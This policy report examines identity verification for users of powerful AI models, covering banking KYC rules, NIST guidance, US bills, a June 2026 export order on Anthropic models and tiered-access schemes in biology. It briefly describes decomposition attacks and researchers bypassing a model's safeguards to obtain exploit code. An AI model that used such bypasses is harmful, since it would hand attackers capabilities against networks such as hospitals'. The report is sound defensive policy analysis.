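# Identity verification requirements for users of powerful AI services

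## What it means to verify an AI user

Identity verification for AI services means requiring users to prove who they are before a provider gives them access to certain models or capabilities. The idea comes from banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to establish who its customers are and what risk they pose. Some AI companies now verify users voluntarily. Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* says the company may ask users for a government-issued photo document and a live selfie before they can use certain capabilities. Governments have considered making verification mandatory. The US Department of Commerce's draft rule *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed requiring companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

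"Verifying a user" can mean several things, and a single request can show the differences. Suppose two people each ask an AI model to list every service that a hospital's network exposes to the internet, with the software version behind each one. One works on the hospital's security team and wants to close any service that should not be open. The other wants to break in for a ransomware crew, a group of criminals who encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the key. Both people send exactly the same message, and the same answer would be correct for both.

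The harm depends on what each person will do with the list, which can't be determined from the message. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a similar example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which may come from someone patching the code or from someone preparing to exploit it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) begins with a biology question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Wybitul places such requests in a grey zone, where the harmfulness of an answer depends on who asked and why.

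A user's own explanation is weak evidence of who they are, because a ransomware crew can type "I am on the hospital's security team" as easily as the real team can. Most of Wybitul's argument rests on this point. Safety training does teach a model to react to signs of legitimacy, but those signs all come from the request and the chat history, which the user writes. Filters that read a model's inputs and outputs have the same weakness. Unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training, takes it away from the security team as well as the crew. Hardening the model against jailbreaks (prompts built to get round its refusals) doesn't help either, since the crew's message is an ordinary request. The provider ends up refusing some honest users and answering some dishonest ones. The answers given to dishonest users can also add up. In a decomposition attack, someone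 splits a plainly harmful question into a series of harmless-looking ones, and the model answers each.

Wybitul therefore wants context from outside the chat. Experts would sort a model's possible outputs into categories by subject and risk, and the provider would attach a verification step to each restricted category. When a classifier detected restricted material, the system would check whether the user held the matching credential. If not, it could refuse and name the credential needed. In Wybitul's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and the question about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate.

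This proposal is conceptual, with no experiment behind it. It is more persuasive where a provider now refuses everyone, because verification then adds an option and takes nothing from honest users. If a provider now answers everyone, honest users lose something, and the gain in safety has to justify that loss. Wybitul estimates the loss for pathogen biology with a keyword search over the topics of a million Claude conversations. About 0.85 per cent of requests touched the subject, so even a crude rule covering all of them would inconvenience few people overall, though it would affect virologists constantly. The share might be higher for network security, since programming is a much more common use of these models.

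If the scheme works as intended, attackers who can no longer gain access through persuasion will try to obtain credentials. The scheme's security will then depend on what a credential proves.

### Four questions

A lawmaker who writes "verify the user" may want to know who the user is, whether they are allowed to use the service, whether their purpose is legitimate, or whether the same person is still using the account. Different checks address these questions, and a member of a ransomware crew could evade each check in a different way.

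| Question | Check that bears on it | How the crew could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Who is this person? | Identity proofing, from a document or from records | Show a genuine passport |
| Is this person allowed? | Comparison with a list, or proof of a licence, job or consent | Send a member whose name is on no list |
| Is the purpose legitimate? | Legitimacy check: declared use set against known business | Register a security consultancy |
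| Is the same person still at the keyboard? | Authentication at login and again during use | Buy a login from a verified user |

Identity proofing establishes that an applicant is a particular real person, usually once, when the account opens. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides it into three parts. Resolution singles out one individual among the people the service deals with. Validation confirms that the evidence is authentic and accurate, and verification confirms that the applicant holds the identity in it. A thief with a stolen passport passes validation but should fail verification, which is why a provider asks for a selfie as well as the document. Anthropic states that it uses the data from its check only to confirm who the user is. An accurate check establishes only the user's true name, so a criminal can pass with their own passport.

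According to NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), an organisation that does not need confidence in a person's real-life identity can use anonymous or pseudonymous accounts. A pseudonymous identifier still lets a provider link one user's visits, which may be enough to notice a worrying pattern over several months.

Deciding what a user may do is separate from verifying who they are. NIST defines "authorize" as a decision to grant access, which a system typically makes by evaluating a person's attributes. A name helps with this decision because the provider can check it against records such as a sanctions list, a register of licence holders or the hospital's staff directory. In security work, the provider may allow someone to use the model, and the owner of a network may allow someone to scan it. A carelessly written rule will confuse these two permissions. OpenAI's *Trusted Access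 for Cyber*, a help page on its programme for vetted security users, treats malicious intent and lack of proper authorisation as distinct faults. For example, a student might scan the hospital's network without permission but only out of curiosity, while a resentful administrator who has permission might scan it out of malice.

Purpose is the hardest of these to find evidence for, because it depends on what the user intends, which can change the day after the check. A provider usually begins with an attestation, the user's own statement, which nobody checks at the time. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* shows how to add firmer evidence.

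In that 2026 paper on control over advanced computing power, customers declare their line of business, intended workloads and regions of operation, and the provider checks these against official records. Shell companies can defeat this check, according to the paper, so it recommends the check as one of several layers and not as a way to stop the most determined adversaries. In the hospital case, the check would expose a self-described security consultant whose registered business is selling furniture, but it would miss a consultancy that the crew had set up properly a year before.

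Easy examples can make verification look simpler than it is. BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety courses, contrasts an unknown entity in North Korea with a genuine cybersecurity firm looking for weaknesses at a bank so that they can be fixed. These two differ in identity, permission and purpose, so almost any check will tell them apart. It is harder to tell the loyal hospital administrator from the resentful one, because they differ only in purpose.

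Authentication checks at each login that the user is the person who went through proofing. Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, the NIST volume on the subject, describe the result as reasonable assurance that today's user is the same as the earlier one. Services must also repeat the check periodically during a session, in case the user has walked away without logging out. These protections work against theft, but Temoshok and colleagues write that in most cases very few technical controls exist against a user who willingly hands over a login.

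NIST warns that an access token, the digital pass that lets an application act for a user, can stay valid long after the user has left, so a service must not treat the token alone as a sign that the user is present. This matters for AI because much AI use works in roughly this way, with a developer's program calling the model through an API (an interface between programs) while nobody sits at a keyboard. NIST says its guidelines do not explicitly address API access on a person's behalf, so a rule-maker who wants continuity of identity for automated use will have to specify much of it from scratch.

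### How banks identify a customer

Most AI proposals take their procedure from the US Customer Identification Program rule for banks. The Department of Commerce used the same name in its 2024 draft rule for cloud providers, and *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, describes the two schemes as similar in many respects. Regulators are also still extending the design within finance. *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), from the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, FinCEN, and four other regulators, proposes identification programmes for companies that issue stablecoins, which are digital tokens pegged to a currency.

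The bank rule, eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, requires a bank to have procedures, suited to its own risks, that let it form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity. Before opening an account, the bank must collect the customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number. For a US person, the identification number is a taxpayer number. A foreigner may instead give a passport number or the number of another government document that shows nationality or residence and has a photograph or similar safeguard. An order from the OCC (2025), a bank supervisor, and two other agencies now lets banks obtain the taxpayer number from a third party instead of the customer.

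After collecting these details, the bank must still verify them within a reasonable time after opening the account. A documentary check uses an unexpired government photo document for an individual, or something like articles of incorporation or a business licence for a company. In a non-documentary check, the bank may contact the customer, compare the details with a credit agency's files or a public database, ask other financial institutions for references, or obtain a financial statement. Its non-documentary procedures must cover people who have no valid photo document and customers who never appear in person. If neither method verifies a company's identity, the bank may have to look at the individuals who control the account.

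Banks have room for judgement in how they verify customers. FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements* accepts a student card or a teacher's confirmation as possible evidence of identity for a child who opens a savings account at school. Existing customers generally need no new check if the bank already reasonably believes it knows who they are.

The eCFR text also requires procedures for when the bank cannot form that belief. These should cover when to refuse the account, on what terms the customer may use it while the bank keeps trying to verify their identity, when to close it, and when to file a Suspicious Activity Report with the authorities. The bank must also compare customers with government lists of known or suspected terrorists. It must keep the identifying details for five years after the account closes, and its records of the documents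 and methods used for verification for five years after making them.

A bank can tolerate some use of an account before verification because it can limit, monitor and close the account, and because laundering money usually takes more than one transaction. An AI provider that copies this procedure should consider the timing carefully, because it cannot take back an answer. If a single session with a model could give someone what they need for a serious attack, allowing provisional use before verification defeats the purpose of the check.

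The bank rule also answers only some of the four questions. It covers identity, but it covers permission only through checks against government lists. A separate provision covers purpose. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer identification programs for banks* (2018), banks must also understand the nature and purpose of customer relationships and monitor them for suspicious transactions. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) summarises the international standard, Recommendation 10 of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body on money laundering, as covering identity, the real owners behind a customer, and the purpose of the relationship. FinCEN and its fellow agencies warn banks that an identification programme alone will not meet their other obligations. A law that required AI companies to run an identification programme without these other duties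 would not make them examine the hospital administrator's purpose.

### Exclusion, deterrence and tracing

An identity check may keep a dangerous user out, discourage one from trying, or help investigators find one afterwards. The Department of Commerce draft has all three aims. It would have let officials prohibit or restrict accounts for certain foreign persons, and officials also wanted to deter abuse of US servers. But much of the concern behind the draft is that attackers are hard to trace. They rent servers under temporary registrations and quickly move to new ones, and foreign resellers may keep no identity records for investigators to demand.

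To exclude users, a provider needs evidence that separates the people who should pass from those who should fail, and needs it before access begins. A name does this only when the provider has a list to compare it with. A member of the ransomware crew who has no criminal record and uses a real passport would pass a properly working identity check. To keep that person away from the hospital's network, the provider would need proof of employment there or the hospital's consent to the scan. Wybitul similarly treats identity checks, which cost under two dollars a user, as useful mainly for audit trails and deterrence, and calls for certificates of competence in the riskiest categories. A malicious user who can get a certificate would still pass.

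Identity verification deters misuse when users expect to be identified and to face consequences, so even an imperfect check can work if people fear it. It will probably do little to deter someone who is beyond the reach of the courts or does not mind being caught. Some commenters on an earlier stage of the Commerce plan thought any such rule would be ineffective because malicious cyber actors are savvy enough to avoid identity verification. That may well be true of skilled groups, and a false identity defeats both exclusion and tracing. The objection is less convincing for amateurs, who matter more once a model can supply skills they lack.

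Tracing needs an unbroken record from a request to an account and from the account to a person. Proofing links the account to a person. Authentication helps link the request to the account, but the provider also has to keep logs of what the account did, because passport scans alone can't show who made a request. Wybitul acknowledges that tying real identities to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks. The record can also identify the wrong person. If the crew bought its login from the hospital employee, investigators will find the employee's name. That may still help them, because the employee knows who paid, but by then the crew will have had its list of exposed services for weeks.

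## What the law requires and what has been proposed

In the hospital case, no general US law appears to require the AI provider to identify either user. As of December 2026, most measures are proposals, and several have stalled or lapsed. A New York law on chatbots and children creates a binding duty from 1 January 2027, but it concerns users' ages, not their names. For eighteen days in June 2026, a federal order also restricted access to two models by nationality, which the provider had no way to check.

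### Cloud computing

The earliest proposals applied to cloud providers, not to companies that offer finished AI models. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require cloud providers to identify customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model. They were responding to a gap in export controls. From October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent time on the same chips, and cloud providers did not have to verify who was renting. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on such rentals, partly because American firms would lose business. They also saw an advantage in renting chips over selling them, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time but nobody can recall an exported chip.

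The scheme depends on a threshold, measured in total computing operations. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, which converts easily into operations. For example, a thousand chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> in a thirty-day month at full load. Above the threshold, a provider would have to gather information about the customer, look for fraud, keep records, and report any customer that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Officials would revise the threshold as training became more efficient. Providers would also have to cooperate with one another, since a customer might otherwise stay under the threshold by splitting a job among several of them.

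A high threshold exempts most customers, but it also limits what the scheme can detect. Egan and Heim addressed the development of AI systems and left the large-scale use of finished models out of their proposal. The ransomware crew only sends a few messages to a model someone else built, which uses far too little computing power to reach any threshold meant for training.

In January 2024 the Department of Commerce published its draft rule on foreign cloud customers, which would apply regardless of how much computing they used. The rule rested on two executive orders. The January 2021 order dealt with foreign hackers who use American servers. The October 2023 order dealt with AI and would require providers to report foreign customers who train large models that could assist cyberattacks, and to make their foreign resellers verify customers too.

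The proposed rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, would first require a provider to determine whether a customer is a "US person", along with everyone who owns at least 25 per cent of the customer or exercises substantial control over it. If all of them are, the rest of the rule would not apply. In practice, the provider would have to ask every customer for some information, because it can't otherwise tell which ones are foreign. It would also have to use reasonable diligence when a customer merely claims to be a US person.

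The provider would collect foreign customers' and owners' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, and telephone numbers, along with the places where the service will be used, the IP addresses used to access the account, and the time of each access. It could then verify identity with documents, other evidence, or both, and would choose which documents to accept. It would have to keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used, a shorter period than the bank rule sets.

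The draft is slightly inconsistent about timing. It requires verification before an account opens, which is stricter than the bank rule, but it also requires providers to set terms for using an account while verification is under way. Anyone adapting the text for powerful AI models should keep the first requirement and drop the second, because a provider cannot take back an answer the model has already given.

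The draft would probably not cover an ordinary chatbot. Its definition of a cloud product requires that the customer can "deploy and run software that is not predefined", and someone who types questions into a chatbot is using the provider's software. Some commenters on the earlier stage of the plan had asked for a narrow definition that would exclude companies selling finished online software. A service that lets an AI agent run any code on rented machines would be harder to classify.

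The draft has never become law, though it does not appear to have been formally withdrawn. The consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records no later step. Quarles' *2023 AI Safety Executive Order Revoked and What Lies Ahead for AI* explains that President Trump rescinded the October 2023 order on his first day back in office. That removed the legal basis for the training reports and the duties on foreign resellers. The January 2021 order came from Trump's first term, so the authority for the basic identity check probably survives, and Commerce could in principle return to that requirement.

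Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues proposed a similar check in the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616), introduced in the US Senate on 19 December 2024. The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office within the Commerce Department and given the office a year to issue know-your-customer standards for sellers of advanced chips and for cloud providers. The standards would have applied to dealings with foreign persons and covered the customer's name, internet address, place of use and real owners. Companies would also have needed a way to identify and report customers or transactions that could threaten national security.

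The bill used a computing threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations to define the frontier models it regulated, nearly forty times the month's work in the example above. The customer standards had no computing minimum and did not cover people who use a finished model. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* lists the bill as defunct. It had little chance of passing, since that Congress ended about two weeks after Romney introduced it.

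Chip sellers face more pressure. In May 2025 Commerce issued guidance that, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn, raised the diligence it expects from companies for exports of advanced chips, including exports to or by cloud providers. But a National Law Review commentary from the same period concluded that no US export control would restrict cloud computing once Commerce formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that the department had already stopped enforcing. The gap that Egan and Heim described in 2023 was therefore still largely open two years later.

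### Rules on the users of AI models

Bills that concern the users of AI models mostly aim to protect children. The best known is the US Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), which Senator Josh Hawley and a bipartisan group introduced on 28 October 2025. Its main purpose is to keep minors away from "AI companions", chatbots that simulate friendship or other emotional relationships. The bill has two versions, and many public descriptions of it match the one that the Judiciary Committee has since struck out.

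The 2025 version covered almost every general-purpose chatbot and would have required users to have an account. On the day the law took effect, companies would have had to freeze all existing accounts until each user supplied verifiable age data. They would also have had to run the same check on new users at sign-up and review verified accounts periodically. Companies could have hired an outside firm to do the checks but would have remained liable for the result.

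For proof of age, the 2025 version accepted a government-issued document or another "commercially reasonable" method that could reliably tell adults from minors and keep minors from using AI companions. A company could not rely on a user ticking a box or typing a birth date. It also could not treat someone as an adult because they shared an internet address or a device with a verified adult, which matters in any household where a parent and a child use the same computer.

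The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, as Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids* reported. Representatives Blake Moore and Valerie Foushee have introduced a companion bill in the House. On 11 May the committee's chairman, Senator Chuck Grassley, sent the Senate bill to the full Senate with an amendment replacing its entire text, and the bill went onto the Senate's calendar. It appears not to have had a floor vote since, and it is not law.

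The replacement text defines an AI companion more narrowly. The chatbot must simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user. It must also show lasting affection, invite emotional disclosures, or present a persistent character as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity. The hospital security team's tool would not normally qualify. The replacement text also allows more ways to prove a user's age. Besides a verified identity document, a company could use age information from the user's bank or credit card account, or from the account on their phone or computer, provided that the bank or the maker of the operating system had taken it from a verified document.

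According to the EFF, a digital rights group, the revised bill still requires companies offering AI companions to verify that their users are adults, using methods tied to a person's real-world identity. The frozen accounts and periodic reviews were in the text that was struck. Biometric Update still described the freeze after the committee vote, but its report also uses the old definition of an AI companion. A designer who borrows either measure should therefore cite it as a 2025 proposal, not a current term of the bill.

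New York has gone further than Congress. On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that bars companies from offering certain chatbot features to minors, such as claiming to be human or to have a personal relationship with the user. The law determines age by the same method as the state's earlier act on social media feeds, with interim requirements until the relevant rules are in force, according to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*. Companies must block the unsafe features for anyone whose age they have not verified and delete the age information after the check, according to Scary Mommy's *New York’s New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors*. Fines can reach $25,000 per violation.

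Under New York's arrangement, people who don't take the check lose the restricted features but keep the rest of the service. The 2025 version of the GUARD Act would have locked existing users out entirely until they complied. New York's arrangement is the better precedent for a rule on powerful models, because a user with no documents could still do ordinary work. A separate New York bill would require users of some AI systems to swear an oath.

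Two broader federal bills on children's safety do not expressly require such checks in their main provisions. Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote on the Kids Online Safety Act before the 2026 midterm elections. The House had passed its package, the KIDS Act, on 29 June. The Senate bill and the corresponding part of the House package both state that they should not be read as requiring age verification. A separate part of the House package does require age checks for some platforms with sexual material. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, has warned that some companies may verify ages even where the law doesn't require it, to identify which users are minors.

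Judging by its label, Nevada's SB 199 is the most direct attempt to regulate identity. Digital Policy Alert's *User identification requirement in Act regulating Artificial Intelligence systems* records that the bill reached the Nevada Senate on 11 February 2025 with a requirement to identify users, and lists it as still under deliberation. That status is probably out of date, because Nevada's legislature holds regular sessions only every second year and its 2025 session ended that June. The bill is best treated as a lapsed proposal unless the state's own records show otherwise.

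| Measure | Fact a company would have to establish | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce cloud rule | Whether a customer is a US person and, if not, who they are | Draft since January 2024, never made final |
| S.5616 | Name, location and owners of foreign customers | Defunct |
| GUARD Act | Whether a user is an adult | Approved in committee, not law |
| Nevada SB 199 | A user's identity | Probably lapsed |
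| New York chatbot law | Whether a user is an adult | Signed, in effect from 1 January 2027 |

Proving age, proving identity and preventing misuse are different aims, and a measure built for one can be useless for another. An age check only has to establish whether a user is old enough. If a phone's operating system confirms that its owner is over 18, the chatbot company may never learn the owner's name. The adults in a ransomware crew would pass this check. An identity check would add their names, but neither check would reveal what they intend to do with a hospital's network. An age check could also turn away a seventeen-year-old who is learning to secure a school's computers.

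The aims also conflict over records. New York requires companies to delete age information once they have used it, which protects users if the company is later hacked. Commerce wanted cloud providers to keep identity records for two years so that investigators could ask for them. Each approach suits its own purpose, but if a lawmaker extended a child-safety check to dangerous cyber capabilities, the provider would have deleted the information needed to trace an attacker. If the lawmaker instead required providers to keep every age record for the police, children and adults would lose more privacy than protecting children requires.

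Three wider federal proposals on frontier AI were before members of Congress in early December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. These main provisions cover developers and their models, and none requires anyone to identify users. A minor clause could still do so, and a designer would need to read the full texts to rule this out. A power to block a model can also become a rule about its users, as happened in June 2026.

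### The nationality order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

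On 12 June 2026, the US government used export control powers to order Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department.

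Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone, including Americans. It said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it did so because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its other models stayed available. The American hospital's security team therefore lost access to both models, although the order was aimed at foreigners and did not require cutting off Americans.

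The information an AI company usually holds would not have helped much in establishing users' citizenship. An internet address gives a rough idea of where someone is, but the order covered a French engineer in Boston as well as one in Paris. A payment card may show the issuing bank's country, but not the user's citizenship. Even a user who had passed an identity check might have shown a driving licence, which generally doesn't establish citizenship. Anthropic would have needed a passport or an equivalent document from each user, plus a way to deal with American citizens who have no passport, and it had no time to arrange either.

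Business customers made the problem harder. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It adds that such restrictions can also cover "deemed exports", in which a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national without anything leaving the country. A foreign employee might reach the model through a coding tool or an automated agent that calls the API, without logging in to Anthropic's service. Anthropic might then know only which company sent the request. The firm advised companies to work out which of their tools and staff could reach the models, and to consider checking AI users' nationality.

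Even if Commerce had adopted the cloud rule and extended it to AI models, the rule would not have established whether a user was a foreign national either. Its definition of a US person includes anyone located in the United States, so the French engineer in Boston would have counted as one, and the provider could have stopped asking questions at that point. Under the June order, the same engineer was a foreign national and had to lose access. Commerce wrote both definitions within two and a half years, but records collected under the cloud rule would not have been enough to apply the order.

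Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Approving organisations was practical because there were few of them and Anthropic could tell which accounts were theirs. But approval by organisation is a cruder test than the original one, because an American company may employ many foreign nationals.

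Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set three conditions, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Lutnick also said the models would no longer need an export licence. None of the three published conditions required Anthropic to find out anyone's nationality.

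The main technical fix was to screen requests rather than users. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The company had disputed the need for the order from the start. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If that is right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 would have done little to keep this capability from them. The government may have had a wider worry. The Next Web mentions reports, based on anonymous sources, that officials feared a China-linked group would use the bypass to reach Mythos's abilities.

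Whatever the merits of the order, a legal condition is unworkable if nobody has collected the information needed to apply it. Commerce's letter used the term "foreign national", but no company could have quickly established the nationality of its users for a product that, by Anthropic's account, it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A provider must either allow or block users whose nationality it doesn't know. Under an export control it will block them, and if it lacks this information for almost every user, the rule becomes a ban on everyone.

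A workable rule would therefore specify the exact fact users must prove, such as citizenship, residence or present location, and the evidence that proves it. It would also specify who must hold that evidence when people use the model through an employer's software, allow time to collect it, and set a default for users who have not yet supplied it, as New York does for users whose age is unverified. Collecting everyone's nationality in advance has drawbacks, especially if the government never uses the information. But Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. If he did so at the same short notice, a provider that still had no record of its users' nationality would have to shut out its American users again.

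## Deciding which uses need which check

The June 2026 order applied one condition to every use of two models, so a hospital employee who wanted help with a spreadsheet lost access along with anyone hunting for software flaws. Under a tiered rule, a provider asks for more evidence about users who could do more harm. The rule's designer first has to decide what puts a use in a higher tier, which could be the model, the kind of request, or how much someone uses the service.

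### Three ways to draw the line

Drawing the line by model is the easiest approach to apply. The provider requires a check for its most capable model and leaves weaker ones open. This covers every dangerous use of the restricted model, including uses nobody foresaw, because unverified people can't use it at all. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) illustrates the danger with a result from Anthropic's testing, in which Mythos took only 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Many organisations take weeks to install a fix after disclosure, which would leave the ransomware crew plenty of time to attack.

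However, requiring a check only for certain models misses whatever the open models can do, which grows with each release. It also burdens the most people, since everyone who wants the best model for ordinary work must pass a check meant for a few dangerous uses. Anthropic avoids much of this burden by offering one model in two versions, an arrangement it has kept since Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as its *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows. Most people can therefore use the full model for most tasks, and restrictions depend on the kind of request.

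A provider needs a classifier like the one in Wybitul's proposal to draw that line. When Fable 5 launched, it could pass cybersecurity, biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* gives Anthropic's estimate that this happened in under 5 per cent of sessions. The share of users affected could be much larger. If each session had an independent 5 per cent chance of being switched to the older model, about 64 per cent of users would be switched at least once in twenty sessions. In practice, the switches probably happen mostly to security staff and biologists, much as Wybitul expected for virologists.

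Setting access rules by type of request also lets a provider withhold some content from everyone, including verified users. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for testing which biology requests models refuse, recommends this for one class of content. Developers would remove it from training data and refuse it to all users, except researchers testing whether the removal had worked. They would open a second class to verified scientists with institutional oversight, and a third to everyone. Even verified researchers would face limits on content about certain high-consequence pathogens. Any such sorting depends on recognising what is being requested, so someone who splits a restricted question into harmless-looking pieces may have every piece treated as open to everyone.

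A threshold based on volume of use can catch some of these people. Egan and Heim proposed one for cloud customers, measured in computing power, and a provider of finished models could count messages instead. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, Carter and Butchello (2026) suggest that even simple monitoring of the number or pattern of a user's queries can flag unusual use, and that providers could require additional verification from high-volume users. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, note that such monitoring can protect privacy, because a provider can notice a sudden surge in downloads without reading anything. They add that it will raise false alarms if the provider lacks good records of normal activity.

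Volume of use is a poor guide to who needs checking when a single answer is enough to do harm. A crew attacking a hospital needs only one list of its exposed services, while the hospital's own security team might run an automated scan every night and look far more suspicious. A limit per account also fails if the crew can open ten accounts, so it needs at least a weak check that makes new accounts harder to open. Checks based on volume burden relatively few people, but these include the developers and companies that rely on the service most. A designer would do best to base checks mainly on the kind of request, use high volume as a reason for further review, and restrict a whole model only when its safeguards can't reliably tell requests apart.

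### Two schemes from biology

Carter and Butchello's framework sorts biological AI tools, which are models trained on biological data to make predictions or designs, by risk and form of access. A user who receives the full model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), can remove the safeguards and share copies, and the developer can never get it back. A developer who offers the tool through an API keeps control of it and can monitor its use. API users therefore need to show less than users who receive the full model at each risk level above the first.

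| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | General model of protein or genome sequences, not validated by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
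| 4, high | Trained on high-risk pathogen genomes and validated with new experimental data | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason for access |

Three features can move a tool up the scale: new experimental data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and the ability to work across many organisms.

Users count as identifiable and legitimate if they pass an automated check of their email address or phone number and show a link to a relevant institution or group. Users who need a reason for access must also give stronger proof of identity, through a call or a government document, and show that they belong to the scientific community, for example through publications or conference attendance. They would also take a course on preventing misuse if one existed. For a specific project, the developer would look at evidence such as grant papers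 and institutional oversight, or contact one of the user's colleagues who knows the plans.

This order reverses the one banks use, with affiliation first and a government document optional even at the top. That makes sense for pathogen research, where someone's institution is better evidence of their work than their legal name is. One weakness is that a "reasonable explanation" can replace missing credentials in the checks of affiliation and scientific standing. This keeps the scheme open to independent researchers, but a patient impostor can also write a reasonable explanation. The framework also doesn't require a check of project plans for API use of the riskiest tools, so much depends on how well the developer monitors them.

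The framework is based on interviews with developers and other experts, and nobody has tested whether its checks stop malicious users. Carter and Butchello report a concern among interviewees that measures of legitimacy favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One interviewee wanted a person, not an automated system, to judge applications. Developers may also have little reason to adopt the framework. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), written by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, reports that these committees reward openly released code and models. Most committees would not count a managed release as a comparable achievement, and someone would have to pay to host the tool for years.

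The second scheme applies a step earlier, to the data developers use to build such tools. It appeared as a policy article in *Science* in February 2026, and Bloomfield and colleagues describe its five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) in more detail in their companion paper. They place the vast majority of biological data in BDL-0, which has no restrictions. BDL-1 covers the genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Users would have managed access to this data, with logs, limits on retrieval speed, and a record of their stated intent.

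Users would need an accredited identity from BDL-2 upward. BDL-2 covers data on how viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection. BDL-3 covers data on the transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and drug resistance of viruses from families likely to infect humans, and users would also need approval for their intended use. BDL-4 covers data on variants more dangerous than known natural strains, from families likely to cause human pandemics. Users would face pre-screening, and the suggested controls include facial recognition. At the top two levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure system where they bring their code to the data and can take out only results that have been checked.

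There is some evidence that withholding data works. The protein model ESM3 performed worse on virus benchmarks when its developers left viral proteins out of its training. But some models predict from genetic sequences alone how well a virus will spread, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their levels would need revision if models can learn dangerous skills from less sensitive data. The scheme also covers only newly created data, so it doesn't restrict data that is already public.

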